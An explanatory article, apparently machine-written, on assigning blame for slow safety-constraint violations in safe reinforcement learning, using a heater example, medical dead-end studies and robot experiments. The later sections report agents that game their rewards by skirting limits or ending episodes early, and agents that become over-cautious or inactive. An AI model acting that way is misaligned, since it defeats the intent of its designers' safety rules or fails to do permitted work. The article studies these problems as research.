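# Assigning blame within a trajectory for safety violations that unfold over many steps

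## Why is it hard to say which action caused a violation that took many steps?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical score. Over many attempts, it learns to prefer actions that lead to better scores. Researchers have applied it to board games, driving, energy management and steering stratospheric balloons. The subfield of safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect while pursuing its task, such as a maximum drug dose or a minimum distance from the car in front.

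When an agent breaks a safety limit during training, the training method has to discourage something the agent did. Sometimes a single action breaks the limit. If one command makes a robot arm exceed its torque limit, the method can penalise that command. Other limits apply over a period of time. A power line can carry too much current for a few minutes without harm, but not for much longer. A car may leave its lane to avoid a pothole, but it may not drive on the verge for half the journey. The agent breaks limits like these through a series of actions, most of which would have been harmless by themselves, and the method has to assign the penalty to one or more of them.

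*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the general problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Researchers call this temporal credit assignment, and it covers blame as well as praise. According to the survey, it is hard because most decision problems take a long time and give feedback late, with "little insight as to which actions caused it". The survey's simplest example is an agent that makes several choices in a row, of which only the first affects the outcome. The outcome of one run gives no reason to pick out the first choice, because the agent made all the other choices in that run too.

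### Policies, costs and updates

An episode is one run of the agent from start to finish. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a prefix is the first *t* steps of a trajectory. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes those probabilities. For example, an agent that picks an action six times in ten may pick it five times in ten after the next update.

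Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps two streams of numbers. The reward measures progress on the task, and the cost measures unsafe behaviour. A designer could subtract one from the other and train on a single score, but then somebody has to guess the exchange rate, and at the wrong rate a large enough reward buys any amount of danger. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps them apart. "Markov" here means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form, which for a single cost reads:

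$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward, $c$ the cost, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and action at step $t$. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget $d$.

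The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks amounts that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 counts for about 0.37 now if it arrives in 100 steps, and for less than 0.01 if it arrives in 500. This is a problem for slow violations, where the harm tends to come late.

The budget also applies to an average over episodes. A policy with a cost of 40 in half its episodes and 0 in the other half has an expected cost of 20, so it meets a budget of 25 even though half its episodes far exceed it. A designer who cares about the failure itself can set the cost to 1 when the failure occurs and 0 otherwise. Apart from discounting, the expected cost then equals the probability of failure, as Kushwaha and colleagues note, and $d$ becomes the largest probability the designer will accept.

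Many algorithms turn the constraint into a penalty and train on $r - \lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. It sets how heavily violations are penalized overall, but it doesn't determine which step is to blame.

That part depends on the policy update. The classic one is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. The agent plays out a whole episode, and the update then adjusts the probability of every action in it according to what followed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, weights each action by the total reward that followed it minus a baseline, which estimates the total reward the policy usually gets from that state. Costs work the same way with the sign reversed. Suppose the policy incurs an average cost of 0.3 from some state onward. If an episode incurs a cost of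 1 from that state, the action taken there gets a weight of −0.7 and becomes less likely. If the episode incurs no cost, the action gets a weight of +0.3 and becomes more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to supervised learning in which the agent's own actions serve as the correct answers, weighted by how they turned out.

This procedure multiplies each action by a number without checking whether the action caused the violation, so the blame depends on how that number is chosen. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* lecture notes point out that the same return may be assigned to many unrelated earlier actions. These errors average out over enough episodes, but the estimate from any one episode is noisy. Because an action cannot affect what happened before it, the update can ignore costs that came earlier. This prevents actions taken after the violation from being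 blamed for it, but earlier actions that played no part in it can still be blamed.

### Violations spread over time

Violations that take many steps come in several kinds, which spread the blame differently. In some, a quantity builds up until it passes a threshold. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026), which presents a method for learning costs from verdicts on whole trajectories, gives the example of the time a car spends outside its lane. Some time outside is acceptable, for instance to avoid wildlife at low speed, but too much is not. The second that crosses the threshold may be no worse than those before it.

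In others, a condition is harmless unless it lasts. An overloaded power line heats up and sags towards the trees below it. At some point, according to the *Power Grid 101 notebook*, it is too late for an operator to act, and the line may break or set a tree on fire. Protective equipment therefore disconnects a line whose current stays above its thermal limit for a given time. Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE, reproduces this. By default, according to its *Parameters* page, it allows a line two steps of "soft overflow" before disconnecting it, but disconnects it at once if the flow exceeds a set multiple of the limit, which is a "hard overflow". *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes the soft rule as disconnection after three consecutive steps. The step to blame is obvious when a hard overflow disconnects the line, but not when a soft overflow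 does.

An agent violates a deadline or an obligation by failing to act, so the trajectory contains no action that broke the rule. For example, a robot may have to return to its charger before its battery runs out, or a valve may have to close within ten steps of an alarm. The agent could have taken the required action at any step before the deadline, and waiting was allowed at every step but the last.

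Finally, a rule may forbid a sequence of actions. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a constraint as a set of prohibited trajectories. One constraint in the paper forbids "dithering", which means moving left, right, left and right again, or the reverse. Another, for Atari games, forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row. Each move is legal on its own, and the fourth differs from the first only in what came before it.

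Some violations mix these kinds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) capped a simulated walker's average speed over the last 50 steps and barred a simulated vehicle from spending more than 15 per cent of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone.

The cost in a CMDP depends only on the current state and action, which is too little information for rules like these. Suppose a machine's heater raises its temperature between readings by 4 degrees on normal heat and by 9 on high heat, and a rule forbids three consecutive readings above 80. The machine reads 85, and the agent chooses normal heat, which takes it to 89. If high heat had brought the machine to 85 from 76, the readings are 76, 85 and 89, and the rule holds because only two exceed 80. If normal heat had brought it there from 81, the readings are 81, 85 and 89, and the agent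 has broken the rule. The state and action are the same in both cases, so the CMDP must assign both the same cost.

Adding up hot readings does not help, because the total doesn't show whether they were consecutive. If each reading above 80 adds a penalty of 1, the sequence 81, 85, 89 has a total penalty of 3. So does 83, 76, 85, 78, 82, which never has two readings in a row above 80. A running sum does suit a rule about accumulation, but even then, whether a step crosses the limit depends on the sum so far as well as on that step.

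Designers still use such counts. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, adds 1 to the count for every overloaded line at every step, and 1 for every line that the simulator has disconnected to protect it. The overload count stands in for prolonged overload, which operators fear, but it gives a brief, harmless overload the same weight as the last step before disconnection. On the benchmark's smallest grid, agents trained under these constraints overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without them. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constrained agents had trouble learning the task at all, so the result is weak evidence about this way of counting.

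Adding the relevant history to the state supplies the missing information. For the heater, the number of consecutive readings above 80 is enough. Grid2Op's observations already include a similar count, the number of steps each line has been in overflow, as its *Observation* notebook shows. Quint and colleagues extend this approach to forbidden sequences in general. They attach a finite automaton, a device with a fixed set of internal states that reads the trajectory step by step, to the agent's environment and add the automaton's current state to what the agent observes.

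The memory matters more in some tasks than in others. Low and Kumar compared agents that received a learned summary of the trajectory so far with agents that saw only the present state. The agents without the summary did worse on three of the walking and driving tasks, but did decently on almost all of them. They suggest that the present state often carries traces of the past, which an agent can learn to use. The same is true of the heater. No setting adds more than 9 degrees, so a machine that now reads 92 must have read at least 83 a moment ago.

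When the state includes the count, a cost function can identify the step on which the third hot reading arrives. That is enough to state the rule, but it doesn't determine which action was to blame, as one bad run of the heater shows.

### The overheating machine

The readings in this run are 70, 74, 83, 92, 85 and 78, and the agent takes one action between consecutive readings. A violation adds a penalty of 1, applied once per episode without discounting.

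| Action | Reading afterwards | Readings in a row above 80 | Chance that the episode contains a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| a1: normal heat (+4) | 74 | 0 | 0.10 |
| a2: high heat (+9) | 83 | 1 | 0.60 |
| a3: high heat (+9) | 92 | 2 | 1 |
| a4: cool (−7) | 85 | 3 | 1 |
| a5: cool (−7) | 78 | 0 | 1 |

The chances in the last column come from the policy, which always begins with normal heat. At 74 it picks high heat with probability 1/6 and otherwise stays safe for the rest of the episode. At 83 it picks high heat with probability 0.6 and otherwise cools and stays safe. At 92 it always cools. A violation requires high heat at both 74 and 83, so its probability at the start is 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.10.

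The violation completes at the third reading above 80, which is the 85 that follows a4. Yet a4 was the right action. At 92 degrees, normal heat would have led to 96 and high heat to 101. Cooling led to 85, which was still too high but was the lowest reading possible. A training method that penalized only a4 for the violation would make the agent less likely to cool a machine at 92 degrees.

The agent's last chance to prevent the violation was at a3, when it could have cooled from 83 to 76 and ended the hot spell after a single reading. But it only faced that choice because it had chosen high heat at 74 (a2).

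The constraint does not settle how to share the blame between the two choices of high heat. Suppose the designer accepts a violation in one episode out of twenty, so that $d = 0.05$. The policy's violation rate is twice that. It can comply by choosing high heat half as often at 74, since 1/12 × 0.6 = 0.05, or half as often at 83, since 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.05. The reward may favour one of these changes, if the heat is more useful at one moment than at the other. But the two are equally good in terms of cost, and a CMDP has no criteria besides reward and cost.

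### Four moments that are easy to confuse

The question "When did it go wrong?" has at least four answers for the overheating machine, and a method that assigns blame based on one answer can look mistaken to someone who has another in mind.

The danger began with a2, which raised the chance of a violation from 0.10 to 0.60. The size of that increase depends on the agent's policy. If the agent always cooled at 83, high heat at 74 would have carried no risk, and a2 would get no blame, even though the action and its immediate effect would be the same. As training changes what the agent tends to do at 83, it also changes how dangerous a2 is.

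Action a3 was the point of no return under any policy, because no heater setting can bring the machine from 92 to 80 in one step. The states beyond such a point are dead-ends, which Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* as states from which a bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does next. In their small navigation game, an agent that has entered a dead-end may wander for a random number of steps, still choosing actions, before it reaches the "death gate". They observe that the states next to a dead-end may offer the last chance to avoid failure.

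They then looked for dead-ends in the records of patients with sepsis in intensive care. They estimate that 12 per cent of the treatments doctors gave to patients who later died reduced the chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Blaming only the final treatment would miss these earlier ones. The estimate comes from neural networks trained on past records, and they could not test the alternative treatments. The figure is therefore not a precise count, but it is a sign that the gap between the fatal step and the failure can be long.

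When chance matters more than it does in the heater example, there may be no clear point of no return. The best available action may leave a 70 per cent chance of failure, and the next action 90 per cent. Fatemi and colleagues handle this by estimating, for each treatment, the probability of a bad outcome if the best possible treatment follows. In a dead-end, that probability is exactly 1.

The violation point, the first step at which the trajectory has broken the rule, is the reading of 85 after a4. It is the only one of the four that an observer can find just by comparing the trajectory with the rule, without knowing how the machine responds to its heater or what else the agent might have done. This is probably why so many methods start from it. Low and colleagues add that, for many safety rules, no later action can undo a breach.

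The episode ends after a5 with the machine at 78, so someone who checked only the final reading would find nothing wrong. In other tasks, the episode ends when the violation occurs. For example, the simulation in *RL2Grid* stops as soon as the grid fails to meet demand.

The number of steps between entering a dead-end and failing affects how well an agent can learn from the failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assumes that an episode ends within a fixed number of steps, $H$, once the agent has entered a dead-end. Its method recognises dead-ends by their discounted future cost, so a failure that costs 1 may count for as little as $\gamma^{H-1}$ at the point of entry. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, that is 0.91, which stands out. With $H = 200$, it is about 0.14, the same as for a state with a 14 per cent chance of immediate failure.

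### Five ways to place the blame

Terminal attribution assigns the whole penalty at one step, either at the violation or at the end of the episode, so the learning algorithm has to infer which earlier actions led to the violation. Learned redistribution trains a model to divide a whole trajectory's penalty, or its safe-or-unsafe label, into a penalty for each step. Temporal-logic robustness expresses the rule as a formula, such as "never three hot readings in a row", and scores a trajectory by the margin with which it keeps or breaks that formula. A step-by-step monitor tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule and penalizes the actions that bring it closer. Counterfactual credit compares the actual outcome with the outcome if the agent had acted differently at one step, and penalizes the action for the difference.

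## Is a single cost at the end enough?

For terminal attribution, the designer only has to know whether a trajectory broke the rule. It comes in three forms. The designer can assign the cost at the violation point and let the episode continue, assign it when the episode finishes, or end the episode as soon as the violation occurs.

Robotics researchers often end the episode when a violation occurs. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), for example, two CMDP algorithms train simulated robots with a cost of 1 for a fall, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. Other rules concern only the final state. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the example of a battery whose charge must finish close to a target. No earlier step can break that rule, so the cost has to come at the end.

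### Blame on the overheating machine

If the update used only each action's immediate cost, it would assign all the blame to a4, the correct action that happened to complete the violation.

REINFORCE and its successors use the cost-to-go, the total cost from an action onward. The violation costs 1, so a1, a2, a3 and a4 each have a cost-to-go of 1, and a5 has 0 because it came after the violation. If the designer assigns the cost at the end of the episode, a5 also has a cost-to-go of 1. If the violation ends the episode, a5 never happens.

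By this measure, normal heat at 70 degrees is as bad as high heat at 83. Subtracting a baseline, which is the cost the policy usually incurs from that state onward, separates the two. They are separated further by a cost critic, a learned estimate of the cost still to come from a given state and action. Averaging this estimate over the policy's choices gives the expected cost of a state. The blame for an action is its immediate cost plus the expected cost of the next state, minus the expected cost of the state where the action was taken. The table shows blame as a positive number.

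| Action | Immediate cost | Cost-to-go | Cost-to-go minus baseline | Blame from an accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: normal heat at 70 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| a2: high heat at 74 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| a3: high heat at 83 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| a4: cool at 92 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a5: cool at 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The critic clears a1 and a4 and splits the blame between the two choices of high heat. Because the machine's response to each setting is certain, these figures equal the advantage of each action: how much better or worse it makes the expected outcome than the policy's average action in that state. Without discounting, they also have a fixed total. If $V(s)$ is the expected cost from state $s$, the intermediate values cancel in pairs:

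$$\sum_t \big[c_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_t c_t - V(s_0)$$

For the heater, that is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

Subtracting the baseline gives the same answer on average. The agent always starts with a1, and one episode in ten then has a violation. a1 gets a blame of 0.90 in that episode and −0.10 in each of the other nine, which averages to zero. After high heat at 74, six episodes in ten end in a violation, so a2's blame averages 0.6 × 0.90 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.50.

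The best argument for leaving a single cost at the end of the trajectory is that nobody has to divide it among the steps by hand. With an accurate critic and no discounting, the critic's estimates already attribute the cost to the actions that raised the risk.

### Dead-end Discovery

Fatemi and colleagues based their search for medical dead-ends on this principle. Their method, Dead-end Discovery, gives a reward of −1 for reaching a bad terminal state, such as death, and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor of 1. It estimates $Q_D^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and the best available treatment at every later step.

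The total can only be −1 or 0, so reversing the sign of its expected value gives a probability. It is the lowest achievable chance of a bad outcome after that treatment, and it has three parts:

$$P_D + F_D + M_D = -Q_D^*$$

$P_D$ is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead-end, and $F_D$ is the chance that it leads directly to the bad outcome. $M_D$ covers later bad luck despite the best possible treatment. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a state is a dead-end exactly when $Q_D^*$ equals −1 for every treatment.

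They turn this into a limit on the policy, which they call the security condition. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or an immediate bad outcome with probability at least $\lambda$, the policy should choose it with probability at most $1-\lambda$. Nobody can measure those chances directly, but together they cannot exceed $-Q_D^*$. It is therefore enough to require

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

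A treatment with an 80 per cent minimum chance of a bad outcome gets a cap of 20 per cent.

In the heater example, high heat at 83 has a value of −1, so its cap is 0. High heat at 74 has a value of 0, because the agent can still cool at the next step, so its cap is 1. All the blame therefore goes to a3. The critic in the table gave more than half of it to a2 because its values are based on the agent's usual choices at 83, while $Q_D^*$ is based on perfect choices.

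At 92, the probability of every action is capped at zero. No policy can satisfy this, because its action probabilities must add up to 1. The condition is only useful before the agent enters a dead-end.

Fatemi and colleagues first tested the method on Life-Gate, the small navigation game in which an agent may wander through dead-ends before reaching the death gate. They also learned a second value, with a reward of +1 for good outcomes, to confirm the first. Even before training had fully converged, the first value was −1 throughout the dead-end region, apart from a few errors, which shows that the penalty at the gate had propagated back to earlier states. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 on the two values identified most of the region's boundary. However, the game is small enough to store a separate value for every state, which is impossible in most real problems.

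### The sepsis study

For the hospital study, Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 sepsis patients in intensive care, of whom 1,881 died. They divided the records into four-hour steps and grouped the treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised each patient's history, and two others estimated the values for bad and good outcomes. The results come from the 20% of patients held out of training.

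The estimate that 12 per cent of treatments reduced dying patients' chances of survival refers to treatments that the networks flagged 24 hours before death. The false positive rate was 0.6 per cent. Among the patients who died, 5 per cent were in a red-flagged state for the whole of their last 24 hours, and 13.9 per cent for the whole of their last eight hours.

Fatemi and colleagues also report that their estimates captured deterioration 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened. This claim is less secure. It rests on 151 patients whose records ran long enough before and after the first flag. In the chart of these patients, the estimates start to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the flag, but that is also when doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors.

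The red flags are also looser than the theory's definition of a dead-end, which requires a value of −1. A red flag needs only a median value of −0.25 across the treatments and a low value for good outcomes. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating the flags as exact dead-ends.

The retrospective data raise a larger doubt. Doctors tend to give the most aggressive treatment to the sickest patients, so a treatment can look harmful because the patients who received it were already dying. Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar estimates and severity scores before the first flag, but this addresses only differences that appear in the records. The study also counts the withdrawal of life support as a bad outcome, and it has no data from a second hospital.

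### Earlier warnings and recovery policies

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the terminal cost but estimated the whole distribution of outcomes instead of its average. Their warning depends on the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, which makes it much more sensitive. If a treatment carries a 5 per cent chance of death, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are deaths, so its value is −0.5 rather than −0.05. At a 10 per cent chance of death, the value is already −1.

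In Life-Gate, this version raised its warnings three steps earlier than the original. On a newer set of 6,188 sepsis patients, it raised them 10 hours earlier on average. It also separated patients who died from those who survived more accurately, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 against 0.66 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Greater sensitivity explains the earlier warnings, but it also causes more alarms for patients who go on to survive. It does not explain the better accuracy, because when the only outcomes are death and survival, the worst-tenth average depends only on the probability of death. With exact estimates, it could not rank patients any better than that probability does. The gain in accuracy probably comes from better learning, since the original method's score rose to 0.77 when Killian and colleagues added only a penalty against overrating unfamiliar treatments. They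 make no causal claims about the treatments.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* uses a similar critic to control simulated robots. Before the task begins, the method uses two million recorded steps to learn a cost critic and a recovery policy trained only for safety. During the task, the critic checks each action the task policy proposes. If the predicted cost is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.

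The method builds on Recovery RL, whose critic estimates the risk of a proposed action as if the task policy will stay in control afterward. While the task policy still performs poorly, that critic rates many recoverable states as unsafe. In the heater example, it would give high heat at 74 a risk of 0.6 and probably block it. The new method's critic estimates risk as if the recovery policy will take over after the action, so it gives high heat at 74 a risk of zero and blocks high heat only at 83.

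The table compares the two methods with SAC, which has no safety constraint, and WCSAC, a constrained version of it that penalises the worst outcomes. Each cell gives the average reward, the violation rate in testing and the number of violations in training. Every violation ended the episode.

| Method | Point robot | Car | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 12.6; 75%; 12,375 | 16.7; 73%; 14,850 | 17.0; 91%; 31,450 |
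| WCSAC | 7.8; 5.5%; 5,739 | 18.7; 3.5%; 6,199 | 1.1; 1.3%; 10,825 |
| Recovery RL | 1.2; 7.8%; 408 | 1.8; 4.3%; 1,006 | 7.0; 22%; 546 |
| Dead-end avoidance | 14.1; 3.5%; 236 | 15.4; 9.1%; 786 | 7.0; 4.8%; 706 |

Dead-end avoidance does best on the point robot. On the car, WCSAC ends with more reward and fewer violations, but it commits nearly eight times as many violations during training. The comparison is biased toward both recovery methods because the violation counts leave out the failures in the recorded data, half of which came from training SAC.

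### What long delays do to the signal

These successes don't test a terminal cost over long delays. The sepsis records cover at most 72 hours, or 18 steps of four hours. The recovery method keeps only the 100 steps before each violation in its recorded data. Some slow violations take thousands of steps to develop.

Discounting is the simplest obstacle to relying on a single cost at the end. The CMDP algorithms in *SafeExplorer* discount costs by a factor of 0.99 per step, a common choice. At that rate, a cost of 1 incurred 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.00004. It counts for 0.37 with a factor of 0.999, and 0.90 with 0.9999.

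Discounting also makes late violations count less than early ones. Suppose a designer sets a budget of 0.05 on the discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.99. A policy that is certain to break the rule at step 299 stays within the budget, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. An agent can therefore comply by postponing the violation. The designer can prevent this by comparing the undiscounted total with the budget. But if the critic still discounts, it assigns an action taken 299 steps before the violation only about a twentieth of the blame it should.

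Fatemi and colleagues removed the discount altogether, which works when every episode is sure to end. They require that a terminal state be reachable from every other state. Without a guarantee like this, the total cost can grow without limit, leaving the critic no finite value to learn.

Even without discounting, the critic has to learn from very few informative steps. A typical critic adjusts its estimate for each state towards the immediate cost plus its estimate for the next state. If all its estimates start at zero, the first violation changes only the estimate for the final step. The next time the agent passes through the step before that, its estimate changes too, and the cost spreads back in this way one step at a time. A neural network speeds this up by generalising between similar states, but it can also spread the cost to states that merely look alike.

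Many algorithms therefore mix the critic's estimates with the costs that actually followed. The CMDP algorithms in *SafeExplorer* do this with generalised advantage estimation, a standard method, using a setting of 0.95. Combined with the discount, this multiplies the influence of a later surprise by about 0.94 for every step in between. While the critic still predicts zero everywhere, the violation is the only surprise, so an action 50 steps earlier gets about 0.05 of the blame and an action 100 steps earlier gets about 0.002. As the critic improves, the surprise moves back to the action that raised the risk, and the distance matters less.

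Because failures are scarce, researchers often add more of them to the training batches. In the sepsis study, two of the 64 examples in every batch were the last recorded steps of patients who died.

The alternative is to use the full cost-to-go of each episode instead of the critic's predictions, but this is noisy. Suppose an action raises the chance of a violation from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Its average blame is 0.01, but in any single episode the blame is either 0.99 or −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The agent would have to take the action about 200 times before the standard error fell to 0.01, the same size as the average, and about 800 times before it fell to half that. The blame assigned to every harmless action in the same episodes is similarly noisy.

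### Agents that skirt the limit or stop early

A cost that counts only violations is the same for a near miss as for a wide margin. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets past two pillars that it could not observe. Every step had a cost, which favoured the shortest path. When the reward penalised only collisions, the arm learned to pass 9.6 millimetres from the pillars. With an added penalty for coming within 80 millimetres, it kept 47.9 millimetres away.

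Hao tested both arms with thicker pillars. At the largest size, the arm trained on collisions alone reached its target safely in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts, compared with more than 88 per cent for the other arm. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 to 50 was a poor substitute, producing a margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

The heater's agent could learn the same habit. It might repeatedly run the machine at 81 and 85 and then cool it to 78. The rule allows these two hot readings, but if the cooler weakened and lowered the temperature by only 4 degrees, the third reading would be 81 and the agent would break the rule.

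Ending the episode creates a different incentive, because it cancels later penalties as well as later rewards. Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and receives an energy penalty of 1 per step. If breaking the rule carries a penalty of 50 and ends the episode, the agent does better to break it at once. When Hao combined a per-step penalty with collisions that ended the episode in preliminary runs, the collision rate rose to 100 per cent.

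*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that idealised agents generally seek termination if rewards are negative and avoid it if rewards are positive. *DERAIL* (2020) turned this into a test with three states, where an agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third and stop. Stopping early is best if the reward at every step is −1, and continuing is best if it is +1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards stopping or continuing will pass one version and fail the other.

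The bias also appears in agents that learn by imitation. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared reward signs in several navigation tasks. With positive rewards, the agents kept going until the time limit and never learned the tasks. With negative rewards, they ended episodes sooner, which helped when completing the task was the only way to end an episode but led to fewer successes in tasks with several possible endings.

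A large enough penalty removes the incentive to stop early. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider deterministic problems in which crossing the cost limit ends the episode. They prove that if the reward for ending this way is low enough, the best policy is also the best policy for the original constrained problem. The state must include the cost so far, unless a single violation ends the episode.

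What counts as large enough depends on everything else the agent could lose. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give a case in which no finite penalty $D$ suffices. From a certain state, the only action reaches the goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and a dead-end otherwise, and it costs $\epsilon(D+1)$. The expected cost is

$$\epsilon(D+1) + (1-\epsilon)D = D + \epsilon$$

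The state is therefore worse than a dead-end, even though the agent can still reach the goal. Raising $D$ does not help, because the action's cost rises with it. Kolobov and colleagues let the agent give up for a penalty of $D$ whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least $D$. With that change, a high enough penalty produces the policy with the least risk of a dead-end. An infinite penalty would be useless when every policy carries some risk, since every policy would have infinite expected cost.

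High penalties have practical drawbacks too. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) notes that agents may neglect a terminal constraint if its reward is too small, while one that is too large can make training unstable and outweigh other aims. *TAP* (2026) points out that in some language-model training, a larger penalty barely changes the update because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

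### Over-caution

If every violation ends the episode, an agent can also become too careful to learn, because it never sees what lies beyond the violation and stays in a small region around its starting point. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation. They tested it in a maze with lava, where TD3, a standard algorithm, learned to reach the goal in 2 of 10 runs. When they gave TD3 a memory of recent steps to help it generalise to unfamiliar positions, it succeeded in all 10 runs on the easy version of the maze and 8 of 10 on the hard one.

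Early termination also has benefits. In the same study, simulated robots learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode, which kept them from wasting time exploring what to do on the ground. Sun and colleagues found that being stricter than the rule can also help. On a car-navigation task with a cost budget, ending the episode at the first cost led to lower costs and higher rewards than tracking the remaining budget.

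Cutting off all future reward after any violation fails when the agent cannot avoid violations early in training. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 constraints on torques, speeds, contacts and walking style. Under this rule, the robot learned nothing and its total reward was 0. They suggest that an untrained robot is always breaking some constraint, so it never gets a reward to learn from.

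Without any reward for the task, penalties can lead to complete inaction. In *RLVP* (2026), a training method that penalises bad steps and rewards good outcomes, removing the outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run. *RLVP* calls this the inaction trap, because the easiest way to avoid penalties is to do nothing useful.

### Ending the episode by degrees

Chane-Sane and colleagues solved the problem on their robot by making termination a matter of degree. At each step, the training method measures how badly the robot is violating each constraint, relative to the worst recent violations, and converts the most serious violation into a termination probability $\delta$. It then multiplies the present and all future rewards by $1-\delta$. The simulation continues, so the robot can still learn to recover.

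$\delta$ can reach 1 for constraints that the robot must never break. For the others, its maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, this method earned a total reward of 683 and broke the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A more complex constrained algorithm earned 593 and broke it 8 per cent of the time. The real robot was still somewhat over-cautious. It climbed stairs sideways in only 42.5 per cent of attempts, and Chane-Sane and colleagues observed that it often refused to try. When they also made following the speed command a constraint, success rose to 85 per cent, but the robot broke the torque limit more often.

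Grading the termination also changes which steps are blamed. The method evaluates $\delta$ at every step, so the robot is penalized for a hard impact when it happens. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies the method to spacecraft, stresses that good behaviour elsewhere in the episode cannot offset the impact. But the penalty for a violation is a share of the reward still to come. In a task with a fixed end, little reward remains near the finish, so a late violation is penalized less than an early one.

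The sign of the reward also matters. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. They found that a violation shrinks penalties along with the rest of the reward. If the penalty for using too much power is −2, a $\delta$ of 0.5 reduces it to −1, and a $\delta$ of 1 removes it. High power use and constraint violations tend to occur together, so the penalty weakens just when it is needed. They therefore rewrote every such penalty as a bounded reward that is never negative, such as a bonus for low power use. Their robot broke no hard constraints, and it spent up to ten times less time violating the soft ones than a robot trained without constraints.

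Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that treating each violation as a chance of termination amounts to maximising reward subject to a minimum probability of "survival" up to a random moment. Adding a constant to every step's reward strengthens the incentive to survive by that constant times the survival probability, so designers can often avoid tuning a separate penalty.

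But a survival constraint, unlike a cost budget, barely distinguishes bad runs from much worse ones. In the version Milosevic and colleagues test, an agent with a total cost of $G$ survives with probability $e^{-\lambda G}$, where $\lambda$ sets how severely violations count. With $\lambda = 0.2$, their setting for simulated walking, the survival probability is below 1 per cent at a total cost of 25, so a run with a cost of 250 counts almost the same. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the average cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays fixed. The problem appeared in one car-navigation benchmark, where their method with a fixed $\lambda$ either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward.

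Graded termination also needs a measure of how bad each step is. The heater's rule doesn't provide one, because it counts the first two hot readings as harmless. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies a similar problem, in which costs the agent cannot see build up until an observer ends the episode. The agent has to infer from those endings how much each earlier step contributed.

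## Can one label on a whole trajectory be turned into a cost for each step?

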